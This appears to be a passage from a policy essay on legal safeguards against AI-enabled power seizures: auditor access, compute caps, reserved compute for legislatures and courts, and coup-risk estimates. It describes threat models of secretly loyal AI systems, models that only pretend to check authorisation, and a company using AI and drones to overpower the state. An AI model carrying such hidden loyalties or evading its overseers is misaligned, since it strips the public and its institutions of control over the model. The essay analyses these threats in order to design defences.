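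The European Union comes closest to a legal right of access. Under its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions. The code focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but it also mentions concentration of power among other risks to consider. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. It lets the European Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers that refuse. An American president cannot dismiss the Commission's officials, although he can threaten Europe with tariffs. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

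| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Who controls the findings | Legal force | Power-seizure risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Models and internal evidence | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Private agreement | METR's autumn assessments were about automated research |
| OpenAI and four assessors | Whatever each agreement covers | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact and request delays | Private agreements | Depends on the agreed scope |
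| White House accord | Whether the company's own controls work | Auditors report to a board committee | None | Not named, though a hidden loyalty could count as an alignment problem |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | New models, 45 days before release | A board in the Commerce Department | Statute, if it passes | Not a stated purpose |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's own published reports | The developer, which can redact trade secrets | State law with fines | Outside the definition unless many people die or property damage is huge |
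| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with a state oversight office | Much the same | State law from January 2027 | Much the same |
| EU code and AI Act | The riskiest models, and source code if the Commission demands it | Developers report to the Commission | Voluntary code, binding law | Code mentions concentration of power |

None of these arrangements is mainly meant to detect a planned power seizure, and several would miss a model that never goes on sale. If the chief executive keeps his secretly loyal system inside the company, where it designs the next generation and advises only him, the 45 days in Warner's bill never begin. METR's team might notice the system, but only because Anthropic chose to let the team in. A statute should therefore cover a model from the start of training, whether or not the developer plans to release it.

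### Leaks, captured auditors and ignored findings

Every auditor is another person who could leak confidential information. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said in a statement carried by ArcaMax that the audit and data-sharing rules in one federal bill could put trade secrets at risk. Theft of model weights would be worse than a leak of trade secrets, because the thief would have the model itself.

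Auditors can avoid most of this by working in the developer's offices, on its machines, and taking no copies away. The July bill would instead send weights to the NSA, creating a second place they could be stolen from. Protecting confidential information in the published report is harder, as METR's redactions show. A fair compromise would send the full findings to a few legislators from both parties and a shorter version to the public. The company currently decides what to remove, but a judge could settle disagreements between it and the auditor.

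SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of the people involved.

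The concern that the company could withdraw access is very hard to answer without a law. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. That addresses money, but not friendship or who can end the arrangement. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence that its staff will contradict their host, though the disagreement was mild because METR agreed that the risk was low.

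Accounting had a worse version of this problem. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that were badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, requiring a new lead partner every five years, and creating a board to inspect the auditors. For AI, Congress could go further and have an outside body assign the auditors, funded by a levy on developers, so that developers couldn't choose a friendly auditor or dismiss a difficult one.

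Officials can also use access to shape models. Dillingham and colleagues call evaluation dual-use because an official who can inspect a model for hidden loyalties can use the same relationship to influence how it behaves. Senator Mark Warner said in a June 2026 statement that he would watch for signs that the administration was using its new partnerships with developers to press them into changes that suited the president (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). An agency that holds the weights could go further and retrain a copy for its own use.

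The danger is greatest when the evaluator can also block a release or cancel a contract. A developer whose product launch depends on an official's approval will listen carefully to his suggestions. An evaluator who can only look and report has far less to threaten the company with. The law could also require evaluators to put every request for a change in writing and send it to the same legislators who receive the findings. An official could still make a request by phone, but he would be breaking a rule, and the company would have a reason to report him.

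But an evaluator who can only report problems may find that nobody acts on them. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, began warning the Securities and Exchange Commission about Bernard Madoff in 2000. The commission investigated Madoff more than once but missed the fraud, which came to light only when he confessed in December 2008. An auditor who discovered that an AI system was secretly loyal to a president would be reporting to people with much stronger reasons to ignore the warning than the commission had.

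The best remedy is to decide the consequences in advance. If auditors found strong evidence of a secret loyalty in a system the government uses, or if a developer refused to show them the records, agencies would have to stop using that system for sensitive work until a court ruled. The auditors would announce that they had made such a finding, even if the details stayed secret. A judge would hear the developer's side within days, which might satisfy Cruz. The president could still defy the court, but he couldn't claim that nobody had told him, and officers deciding whether to obey him would also know about the finding.

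A legal right to see the records also does little for an auditor who cannot review them fast enough. A plotter's AI systems could write training code far faster than she could read it. She would need strong AI models of her own and enough chips to run them on a developer's entire training history. She may not get these if one company or government office controls most of the computing power.

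## The case for limiting exclusive control of computing power first

A judge who refuses to sign an order, or an auditor who reports a secret loyalty, can stop a plotter only if the plotter isn't strong enough to ignore them. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that becomes strong enough. Its AI systems take over its research and then nearly all its other work, and it fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of tiny drones, uses them to disable important military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state.

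The government in this story tried to enforce its law, but by then the company was stronger than the state. People who would first limit exclusive control of computing power, or compute, conclude that the law should prevent such an imbalance, because rules on conduct only work when the state is strong enough to enforce them.

Chips are also easier to police than intentions, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre, while a prosecutor may never prove what a chief executive meant by an instruction to his AI researchers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a regulator could trace most of them starting from that company. Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. By the end of 2025 OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power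 about 1.5 million American homes.

### Why sharing the model is not enough

Suppose a company and a legislature's security office have the same AI model, but the company has a million chips and the office has 10,000. If each chip can run ten copies of the model, the company can run 10 million copies and the office 100,000. If one copy would need a million days to find a way into the army's drone-control software, the company would find it in 2.4 hours. The office, looking for the same flaw in order to fix it, would need ten days.

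Extra copies do not speed up all work equally. If the company and the office each also needed five days to test on real drones, the company would take 5.1 days and the office 15, so a hundredfold advantage in chips would make the company only about three times as fast. Davidson and colleagues suspect that political strategy gains less from extra workers than technical research does. The imbalance in chips therefore probably matters most for hacking, weapons design and AI research. Davidson and colleagues still count strategic skills as exclusive if everyone can use the model but only one group has enough chips to get the best results from it.

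### Who has the chips

Most of the largest owners of AI chips do not build the strongest models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth.

The table estimates how much compute the largest developers used, whether or not they owned it, based on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

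| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mostly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mostly rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company |
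| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The ranges are wide because outsiders have to work from electricity figures, spending and press reports. A regulator with the power to demand the records could make much more precise estimates.

These five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. But those two companies' compute has been growing faster than the industry's. If they started with 20% between them and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects a similar shift because the two companies make more money from each chip and can outbid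 everyone else.

The split between countries is more lopsided. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American law could therefore cover most of that compute.

### Could a company overpower nations?

Cotra argued in June 2026 that a small lead in AI could become overwhelming. As AI gets better at hacking, fraud, propaganda and controlling drones, people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against it. They can now choose among several roughly equal suppliers, but once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger gap in ability. If research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

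At that point, no other company's AI might be good enough to defend against the leading company's. The police and the army would then have to rely on the leading company's systems for protection from that same company. If those systems were loyal to the company, Cotra writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the government. The company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. This scenario depends on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody knows.

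Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time to work on safety. She prefers two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it, and train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that make it hard for the chief executive to change this secretly. Outsiders would have to verify that companies follow both rules.

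The rule on selling models would end secret leads, but it would not equalise the number of copies each side could run. A company could sell its best model to the legislature's security office and still have a hundred times as many chips as the office has. The rule would therefore work better alongside limits on compute.

### Limits on companies

The bluntest limit is a cap on the share of AI compute that any one company may control, say 25%. The cap would have to count rented chips, because a cap on ownership would restrict the cloud companies but barely affect OpenAI or Anthropic. No developer in the table uses 25% of the world's compute today, which should make the cap easier to pass. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the same size and grew as in Epoch's illustration, each would reach the cap in a little over three years.

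Chip makers and cloud companies could enforce the cap by reporting large sales and leases to a regulator and refusing any that would take a customer over the limit. A company over the limit could rent out some of its chips. SpaceX already rents out chips by choice, and in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

American banking has a similar cap. Since 1994, federal law has generally barred a bank from buying a bank in another state if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. A bank can still pass 10% by attracting customers. A compute cap with the same exception would not stop a developer from renting more chips, but it would limit acquisitions in a crash. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like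 those that hit the railways, unless regulators act first.

A cap also needs a good unit of measurement. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A company with chips well suited to running agents could stay under a cap measured in H100s and still run far more agents than its rivals, so the regulator would have to update the unit regularly.

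Davidson and colleagues would encourage separate companies to handle different stages of the business, such as adapting models and selling access to them, and would discourage AI developers from designing their own chips. They do not propose a numerical cap.

They do want developers to report who is using AI, for what, and with how much compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report their largest training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new law should also cover running finished models, because a plotter may not need to train anything. It could require a report whenever one internal project uses more than 5% of a company's chips for a week. If a developer rents its chips, the regulator could compare the report with the cloud company's bills. Google owns its chips, so an inspector would have to check its internal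 records and electricity use instead.

A report may arrive after the damage is done. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that projects using a lot of compute should need approval from more people and closer review, since they are the most likely to produce a powerful model without safeguards, or a model with a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect. The software that assigns chips to jobs could block any very large job until, say, the head of security, an independent director and an outside inspector had all approved it. The limit would have to apply to each person's or project's total use, or an executive could avoid it by splitting one large job into fifty small ones. Auditors would also have to check that the chief executive cannot bypass the software.

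### Capacity for legislatures, courts and auditors

A government can strengthen the people who are supposed to restrain the strongest group, instead of holding that group back. When a strategic capability is too disruptive to release publicly, Davidson and colleagues want trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, auditors and regulators, to get the same access to it as the head of state and the developer's executives. These outsiders also need chips, for the reason shown by the drone example.

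Suppose the law reserved 5% of the company's million chips for the legislature's security office. The office would then have 60,000 chips and could find the flaw in 40 hours instead of ten days. The company would still find it in about two and a half hours, so the office would need a head start. If the company could not run a new model at large scale until the office had been using it for two days, the office would have time to find the flaw, though perhaps not to fix it. The approval rule for large jobs could enforce that delay.

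This would be expensive, because the government would probably have to pay for the chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Reserving 5% of that would cost about $2 billion a year for this one developer, and more as its spending grew. Most of the time the office would need far less, so the developer could use the reserved chips to serve ordinary customers until the office needed them.

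The cloud company must not be able to read the office's work or cut off its computing power during a dispute. Contracts with several cloud companies would help, as would a small set of chips in a building that Congress controls. Courts and auditors should have their own allocations of computing power, because a legislature controlled by the president's party might not share its allocation with them.

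Public compute could also help limit exclusive control. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers access to AI computing, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. These programmes are meant for research, and they would have to be far larger to check a frontier developer. A public cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would have less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A president could also take over a federal cluster, which is a reason for states to own some of the capacity.

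### Conditions on a national project

The United States might eventually merge its leading developers into a single national project, and a congressional commission has already called for one modeled on the Manhattan Project. Davidson and colleagues think this could greatly increase the risk of a coup, partly because nobody would have rival models to check the project's own models with for secret loyalties. The project would also have no competitors pushing it to share its best systems, and one hidden flaw could affect every AI system in the government and the army.

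They would avoid centralising unless it was necessary to reduce other risks, and would attach conditions to any project that went ahead:

- the government would work in partnership with private companies rather than nationalise them, and several companies could adapt the project's models and sell access to them;
- legislative committees and courts would oversee the project, ideally with allied governments;
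- written rules would forbid using the AI for personal or party advantage, and would require the project to share its strongest capabilities with several independent groups;
- no official could make the most important decisions alone, and the legislature might have to approve the appointment or dismissal of the project's leaders.

The last condition would be hard to impose in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before the president dismissed an executive official. Congress has more power over money. It could fund the project one year at a time and make each payment depend on its own inspectors reporting that the project had met the conditions. It could also leave the data centres with private companies, whose staff the president cannot dismiss.

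Davidson and colleagues cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as an example of the role allies can play. It set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on nuclear weapons and required Britain's consent before the United States used the bomb against another country. Britain gave that consent in July 1945. But Roosevelt and Churchill made the agreement in secret, so it did not help Congress restrain a president.

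### No one, one actor, a few or everyone

Spreading AI capabilities reduces the risk of a coup but can increase the risk of proliferation, where terrorists or hostile states get hold of those capabilities. Davidson and colleagues compare the two risks according to who can use a dangerous capability, with the reasoning set out in the table.

| Who can use it | Risk of a coup | Risk of proliferation |
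|---|---|---|
| No one | Low, provided nobody can get around the safeguards | Low, on the same condition |
| One actor | Very high, because nobody else can match it or see what it is doing | Fairly low, unless someone steals the model |
| A few independent groups | Much lower, because they can watch and oppose one another | Somewhat higher, because more people could leak it |
| Everyone | Low, if computing power is also widely spread | High for weapons design, negligible for most other abilities |

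Their firmest advice is never to let anyone have sole access to a capability. Locking it away from everyone can lead to that outcome, because an executive who gets around the lock becomes the only person with access.

How widely to share AI depends on the capability. Several government bodies should oversee military AI, but few people should be able to use it. Hacking tools should go first to those who protect critical systems, under close supervision, and to others later. Employees and auditors should have the strongest AI for AI research, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty into an AI that is too sophisticated for the others to find. Strategic advice can usually go to everyone, since advice on winning an argument in Congress, for example, is not much use to a terrorist.

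Anthropic has already tried something similar in cybersecurity. In 2026 it gave companies including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in their software. But Anthropic chose the companies, and a law meant to prevent coups could not leave that choice to the developer.

Cotra's proposal to sell every internally used model to anyone fits this scheme badly. It would be reasonable for a model that gives good strategic advice, but dangerous for one that can design weapons. Restricting sales of the most dangerous models to vetted buyers would solve much of this problem, provided someone other than the developer vetted them. Limits on chips largely avoid the problem because they do not require anyone to release a model.

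### Rivals abroad and security at home

The Epoch AI figures make the usual objection to limiting American companies, that China will not limit its own, less worrying. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China, and Huawei, China's leading chip designer, should produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. A cap would also change who uses American chips without reducing their number. If no company could use more than a fifth of the American total, the largest could still have about 14% of the world's compute, compared with 10% for all of China.

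That margin is narrow, however, and China could put all its chips into one project. China's access to compute is also hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI says American export controls generally allow, with some restrictions. A cap should therefore rise automatically if a foreign project comes close to the largest American one. Reporting rules and reserved capacity for auditors would slow the leading developers much less in a race, because they would take away few of those developers' chips.

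Smuggling also weakens the claim that chips are easy to count. Hiding chips inside the United States would be harder, because a plotter would also have to hide the building and its power supply. A more lasting problem is that developers may come to need fewer chips, or no longer need to keep them in one place. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes how decentralised computing and other technologies could undermine rules that rely on large data centres. Stanford HAI cites a model that matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Small models would let more people do useful work, but whoever had the most chips could still run the most copies.

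Critics also worry that reserved capacity would make models easier to steal. It need not, because legislators and auditors could use the model on protected machines without receiving a copy. The worry that a cap would make developers rush is harder to answer. A developer that is well ahead can stop and fix a dangerous model without losing its lead, but a cap that keeps its rivals close makes this harder. Supporters of a cap can reply that a large lead also gives its owner time to prepare a coup, but that does not make the race safer.

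### Limits that leave the state free

A cap on companies' computing power does not restrain a president, and it could help him. He would face several medium-sized developers instead of one giant, and they might all be too weak to refuse his demands. In a comment on Cotra's article, a reader named Linch argued that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalisation, the executive branch would control what the models were trained to do and when developers released them. The president could also exempt his own project from the cap.

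Several companies would still be harder to coerce in secret than one, and supporters can also extend the limits to the government. The law could forbid any agency to take control of a developer's chips without a vote of Congress, with a short deadline for the vote in an emergency. It could also apply the conditions for a national project to any arrangement that gave officials similar control, under any name. The cloud companies would have to refuse an order that lacked the vote. Some might comply anyway, but the president would have to break a clear law in front of several companies to get the chips.

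The reserved capacity and the conditions on a national project should therefore come before a cap on companies. Both would help prevent a power seizure by a president as well as by a chief executive, and Congress could adopt them without deciding how large a company should be. A cap becomes more urgent if a president is less likely to attempt a seizure than the head of a company that is widening its lead over rivals.

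## Who is likely to seize power, and which safeguard would stop them

People disagree about which safeguards to entrench first partly because they disagree about who is most likely to try to seize power. Those who fear the heads of AI companies tend to start with audits, chips or safeguards against secret loyalties, while those who fear heads of government tend to start with safeguards on the armed forces and the government's own AI.

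### One author's estimates

nonplus, a pseudonymous author, published a set of estimates in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026. They put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century, and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend.

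Routes that include a head of government account for more than half of the 23%. In one of the two likeliest, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. nonplus puts routes led by the head of an AI company at only about 8% in total, mainly because the company's own government is well placed to notice the company's growing power and strong enough to step in.

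These are one person's judgements, with wide ranges, and nonplus says they mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. They also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and is aligned. Someone who gave superintelligence an 80% chance, and alignment a 70% chance if it came, would put the risk of both happening and a tiny group taking control at about 13%. The estimate leaves out a president who seizes one country for good but never controls the world's future, although that would also count as a power seizure.

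Davidson gave a rougher figure in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". He imagined two doubtful steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working, and gave each a chance of about 40%. Multiplying them gives 16%, and he added that the total should perhaps be higher because a president, not just a company, could attempt a coup.

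Davidson also thinks it would be hard in practice for a company to take control of an army's AI, because the army would use hundreds of different systems. The company's secretly loyal model would have to build or corrupt many of them without the military's contractors noticing, and the armed forces already look for foreign spies.

Cotra is more worried about the leading company, since the police and the army might come to depend on its AI for protection. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a version of this in which the government helps without knowing it. The chief executive installs secret loyalties in successive generations of models, and once the models are widely used, the government forces his competitors to merge.

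The dispute is about whether a government would notice in time if a company tried to seize power. nonplus's low figure for companies is partly based on the prediction that it would, so the figure is a poor reason to leave out the inspections that would help the government notice.

### What limits a president

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture republished by LawAI, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations constrained every earlier expansion of presidential power, and that AI eliminates those constraints. He notes that Lincoln used the telegraph to centralise military command and later presidents used radio and television to speak directly to the public.

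Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms through which AI could increase presidential power. One is emergency powers, which a president could expand during a crisis caused by AI, such as an attack with autonomous weapons. Another is speed, because AI can push decisions through faster than people can review them. The last concerns the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. No president has had that control in practice because, as Rozenshtein explains in a passage quoted in a Lawfare reply, one person cannot process information from millions of employees or supervise 400 agencies.

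A president who worked twelve hours a day and spent five minutes on each decision could review 144 decisions a day, while an AI system that had learned his preferences could review every administrative decision. Rozenshtein's abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop describes such a system monitoring whether agencies are in line with the president and inserting his preferences into countless administrative decisions. In the Executive Functions interview *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he discusses automated systems that act as a presidential "oracle" across the government.

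Much of this could be legal, since elected presidents are supposed to direct their officials. But a president could lawfully replace or bypass the people who would refuse an unlawful order, long before giving one. Rozenshtein's suggested remedies include stronger congressional oversight and AI that follows the law.

So far this is a forecast. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the best AI systems had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. The president's opponents will also have AI. Page's *AI and democracy* (2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements, and a darker one that resembles Orwell's *1984*.

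### Who has tried it before

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Few of the attempts took place in well-established democracies. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have withstood military coups well but have recently done much worse against leaders who remove checks from within. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that since the Cold War, takeovers from within have become the most common way for a democracy to end.

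Dictators also have most to fear from insiders. Svolik found that coups removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A safeguard that keeps outsiders away from weapons but does not restrict people with authorized access would not have stopped most of these plotters.

A military coup depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and so join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the old government has already fallen. They may also gather the senior commanders, tell them everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait for someone to object.

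The same logic can defeat a coup. When officers stormed Spain's parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos phoned regional commanders and then appeared on television in uniform to support the constitution. The plotters surrendered the next day.

Presidents who try to seize power in one night also need the army. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori closed Congress in 1992 with military support and ruled until 2000. When Pedro Castillo announced in 2022 that he was closing Congress, the armed forces refused to back him, and police arrested him within hours. After losing Brazil's 2022 election, Jair Bolsonaro discussed overturning the result with his military chiefs. The heads of the army and air force refused, and the Supreme Court convicted him in 2025 of attempting a coup.

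A leader who takes power gradually may not need soldiers until late, if at all. Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998 and brought the courts and the electoral authority under his influence over many years. Officers removed him in April 2002, but loyal troops and crowds of supporters brought him back within two days. An election can still reverse the process if it comes soon enough. Poland's Law and Justice party spent eight years extending its control over the courts and then lost power at the 2023 election.

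Companies have seized territory, but rarely in their home countries. The East India Company conquered much of India, and by the early 1800s its army was about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament gradually tightened its control of the company, and the Crown took over the company's territories in 1858. This fits nonplus's view that a company's own government is its main obstacle, although Parliament took decades to bring the company under control.

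History is a better guide to who wants power than to whether they will get it, because almost all past plotters needed other people's help. The scarcity of past attempts by chief executives is even weaker evidence, since none of them has had an automated army or research staff. The people who might refuse to help could also be gone before anyone starts plotting. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't.

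### Which safeguard would stop which route

The ratings in the table apply to the stronger version of each safeguard, including a signature from someone the president cannot dismiss, a rule against partisan use of government AI, and both reserved computing capacity for legislators and limits on companies. "Blocks" means the safeguard alone would stop many attempts. "Slows" means it would make attempts harder or give others more time to respond.

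| Route | Military command | Elections | Ban on secret loyalties | Auditor access | Compute limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President wears down courts, agencies and elections | Misses: he needs no troops until late | Slows: he loses one tool, and others can sue | Misses: the AI obeys him openly | Slows: logs reveal abuse, but others must act | Slows: his opponents have strong AI too |
| President sends automated troops against Congress | Blocks: someone outside his control must sign | Misses: he is already defying the vote | Slows: a supplier risks prison for a hidden override | Slows: auditors may find the override first | Misses: the army already has the robots |
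| President and a leading AI company act together | Slows: the company may help him evade the signatures | Slows: the company can campaign for him privately | Slows: a secret deal is illegal, but he can issue pardons | Slows: company records may expose the deal | Slows: he cannot seize chips without a vote, but the company can share them |
| Company leader makes widely used AI secretly loyal | Misses: the machines only pretend to check signatures | Misses: he does not need to win votes | Slows: helpers fear prison | Blocks: full records could reveal the loyalty early | Slows: rivals' models can check his |
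| Company leader builds a private AI workforce stronger than the state | Misses: he builds his own weapons | Misses: he does not need to win votes | Misses: the AI may be openly his | Slows: usage logs give early warning | Blocks: he cannot gather enough chips unnoticed |
| General uses automated units | Blocks: no officer commands enough machines | Misses: he ignores elections | Slows: the supplier's staff fear prison | Slows: auditors may find altered software | Misses: he uses the army's own systems |
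| Autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | Misses: its army follows other laws | Misses: its rulers do not depend on fair elections | Misses, unless it plants loyalties in American AI | Misses: auditors have no access there | Misses, and a strict cap might help it |

American law can do very little about the last route, even though nonplus considers it one of the two largest. Davidson told AXRP that an autocrat such as the leader of China or Russia has already taken at least half the steps. He suggested selling such countries only AI with guardrails against centralising power, but worried that this would only delay the problem until China could supply other autocracies itself. The ban and the audits might still catch foreign interference at home. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* lists hostile foreign governments among those who might gain control of another country's automated weapons.

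### A weighted ranking

We assume that a safeguard stops half of the seizures that would otherwise succeed by a route it blocks, a fifth of those by a route it slows, and none of those by a route it misses. These fractions are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real effects.

The routes also need weights. The starting weights are invented to fit nonplus's totals, and each point is one percentage point of risk. Of the 23 points, 5 go to the foreign autocracy, which the calculation leaves out because none of the safeguards would stop it. The 8 points for company leaders cover only those who act without the president. Leaving out the autocracy raises their share from about a third to 44%, so the choice facing an American legislator is closer than it appears from nonplus's headline figures. The other two columns describe different views of the danger.

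| Route | Starting weights | Force is the main danger | Backsliding is the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| President wears down checks | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| President sends automated troops | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| President and AI company | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Company leader, secret loyalties | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Company leader, private workforce | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| General | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Auditor access blocks the secret-loyalty route, which has 4 points, and slows the other five routes, which have 14 points in total. It therefore removes 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 4.8 of the 18 points. The first column of results below comes from the same calculation for each safeguard.

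| Safeguard | Starting weights | Same weights, but officials ignore findings against the president | Force is the main danger | Backsliding is the main danger, and the elections rule blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military command | 2.0 | 2.0 | **4.3** | 1.6 |
| Elections | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | **5.1** |
| Ban on secret loyalties | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Auditor access | **4.8** | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
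| Compute limits | 4.4 | **4.4** | 2.5 | 3.8 |

Auditors narrowly rank first under the starting weights, which assume they would stop half of secret-loyalty plots. If they stopped fewer than 40%, compute limits would rank first. Compute limits also rank first if nobody acts on the auditors' findings against a president, as in the second column.

Military safeguards rank first when armed force makes up a large part of the risk, but they would lose that position if plotters switched to other methods. If half of the presidents whom the signature rule stopped from sending troops succeeded by wearing down the courts instead, the score would fall from 4.3 to about 3.1. Such switching would lower the score for auditors less, because they would be watching both routes.

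The elections rule is the best one to entrench first only if half of the domestic risk comes from democratic backsliding and the rule blocks that route rather than just slowing it. The first condition is quite plausible given how democracies have ended since the Cold War. The second is less plausible, because a president can put loyalists in the courts without misusing any government AI.

The ban on secret loyalties never ranks first in the table. With the starting weights, it would rank first only if it stopped more than 85% of secret-loyalty plots by itself, which is very unlikely if nobody can inspect the models.

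### Safeguards that need one another

Each safeguard is scored as if Congress had passed nothing else. This underrates the ban in particular, because its effect depends on the auditors.

Suppose a plotter offers an engineer $10 million to help install a secret loyalty. She would pay $50 million to avoid prison and $2 million to avoid losing her job. If Congress has passed the ban but there are no auditors, she might see a 5% chance of prison, which costs her $2.5 million on average, so she takes the money. If there are auditors but no ban, she might see a 50% chance of losing her job, which costs her $1 million on average, so she still takes it. With both, she might see a 50% chance of prison, which costs her $25 million on average even without counting the loss of her job, so she refuses. Deterring her therefore takes both safeguards, but a plotter who no longer needs engineers would not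 have to bribe one.

Without a rule to apply, auditors also have trouble saying what is wrong with a system. If they find that a purchasing system adds points to one company's bids, the developer can call it a judgement about quality. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, makes the related complaint that the White House accord of September 2026 provides no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

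The ban and the auditors both depend on somebody strong enough to act when the auditors find a violation. Legislators with their own computing capacity, rival developers and armed forces that a plotter does not control would all help. These groups also depend on the auditors, because having several developers provides no extra check if their models all share a hidden loyalty.

Some safeguards can make things worse if adopted alone. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need secret control of only 10% of an army's AI systems, provided the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. If a law ordered every armed machine to stand down in such a crisis, the 90% would comply and the secretly loyal 10% would have no opposition. A shutdown rule therefore needs auditors to check that it works on every machine, and human soldiers who can still act when the machines stop.

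### The case for passing several at once

If the safeguards depend on one another this much, it may be better to entrench them as a package than to rank them. A plotter needs only one open route and will look for it. A package also protects against being wrong about who the plotter will be, which matters a lot when the best available probabilities are guesses.

The same illustrative numbers give a rough estimate of how much a package might add, assuming that each safeguard works independently on whatever risk the others leave. For example, if two safeguards each slow a route, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its risk remains. With the starting weights, all five together remove about 11.3 of the 18 points, compared with 4.8 for the best single safeguard. The separate scores add up to 15 points, but that sum counts some plots more than once because several safeguards would stop them. If the ban needs auditors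 to work, the package's advantage over any single safeguard is even larger.

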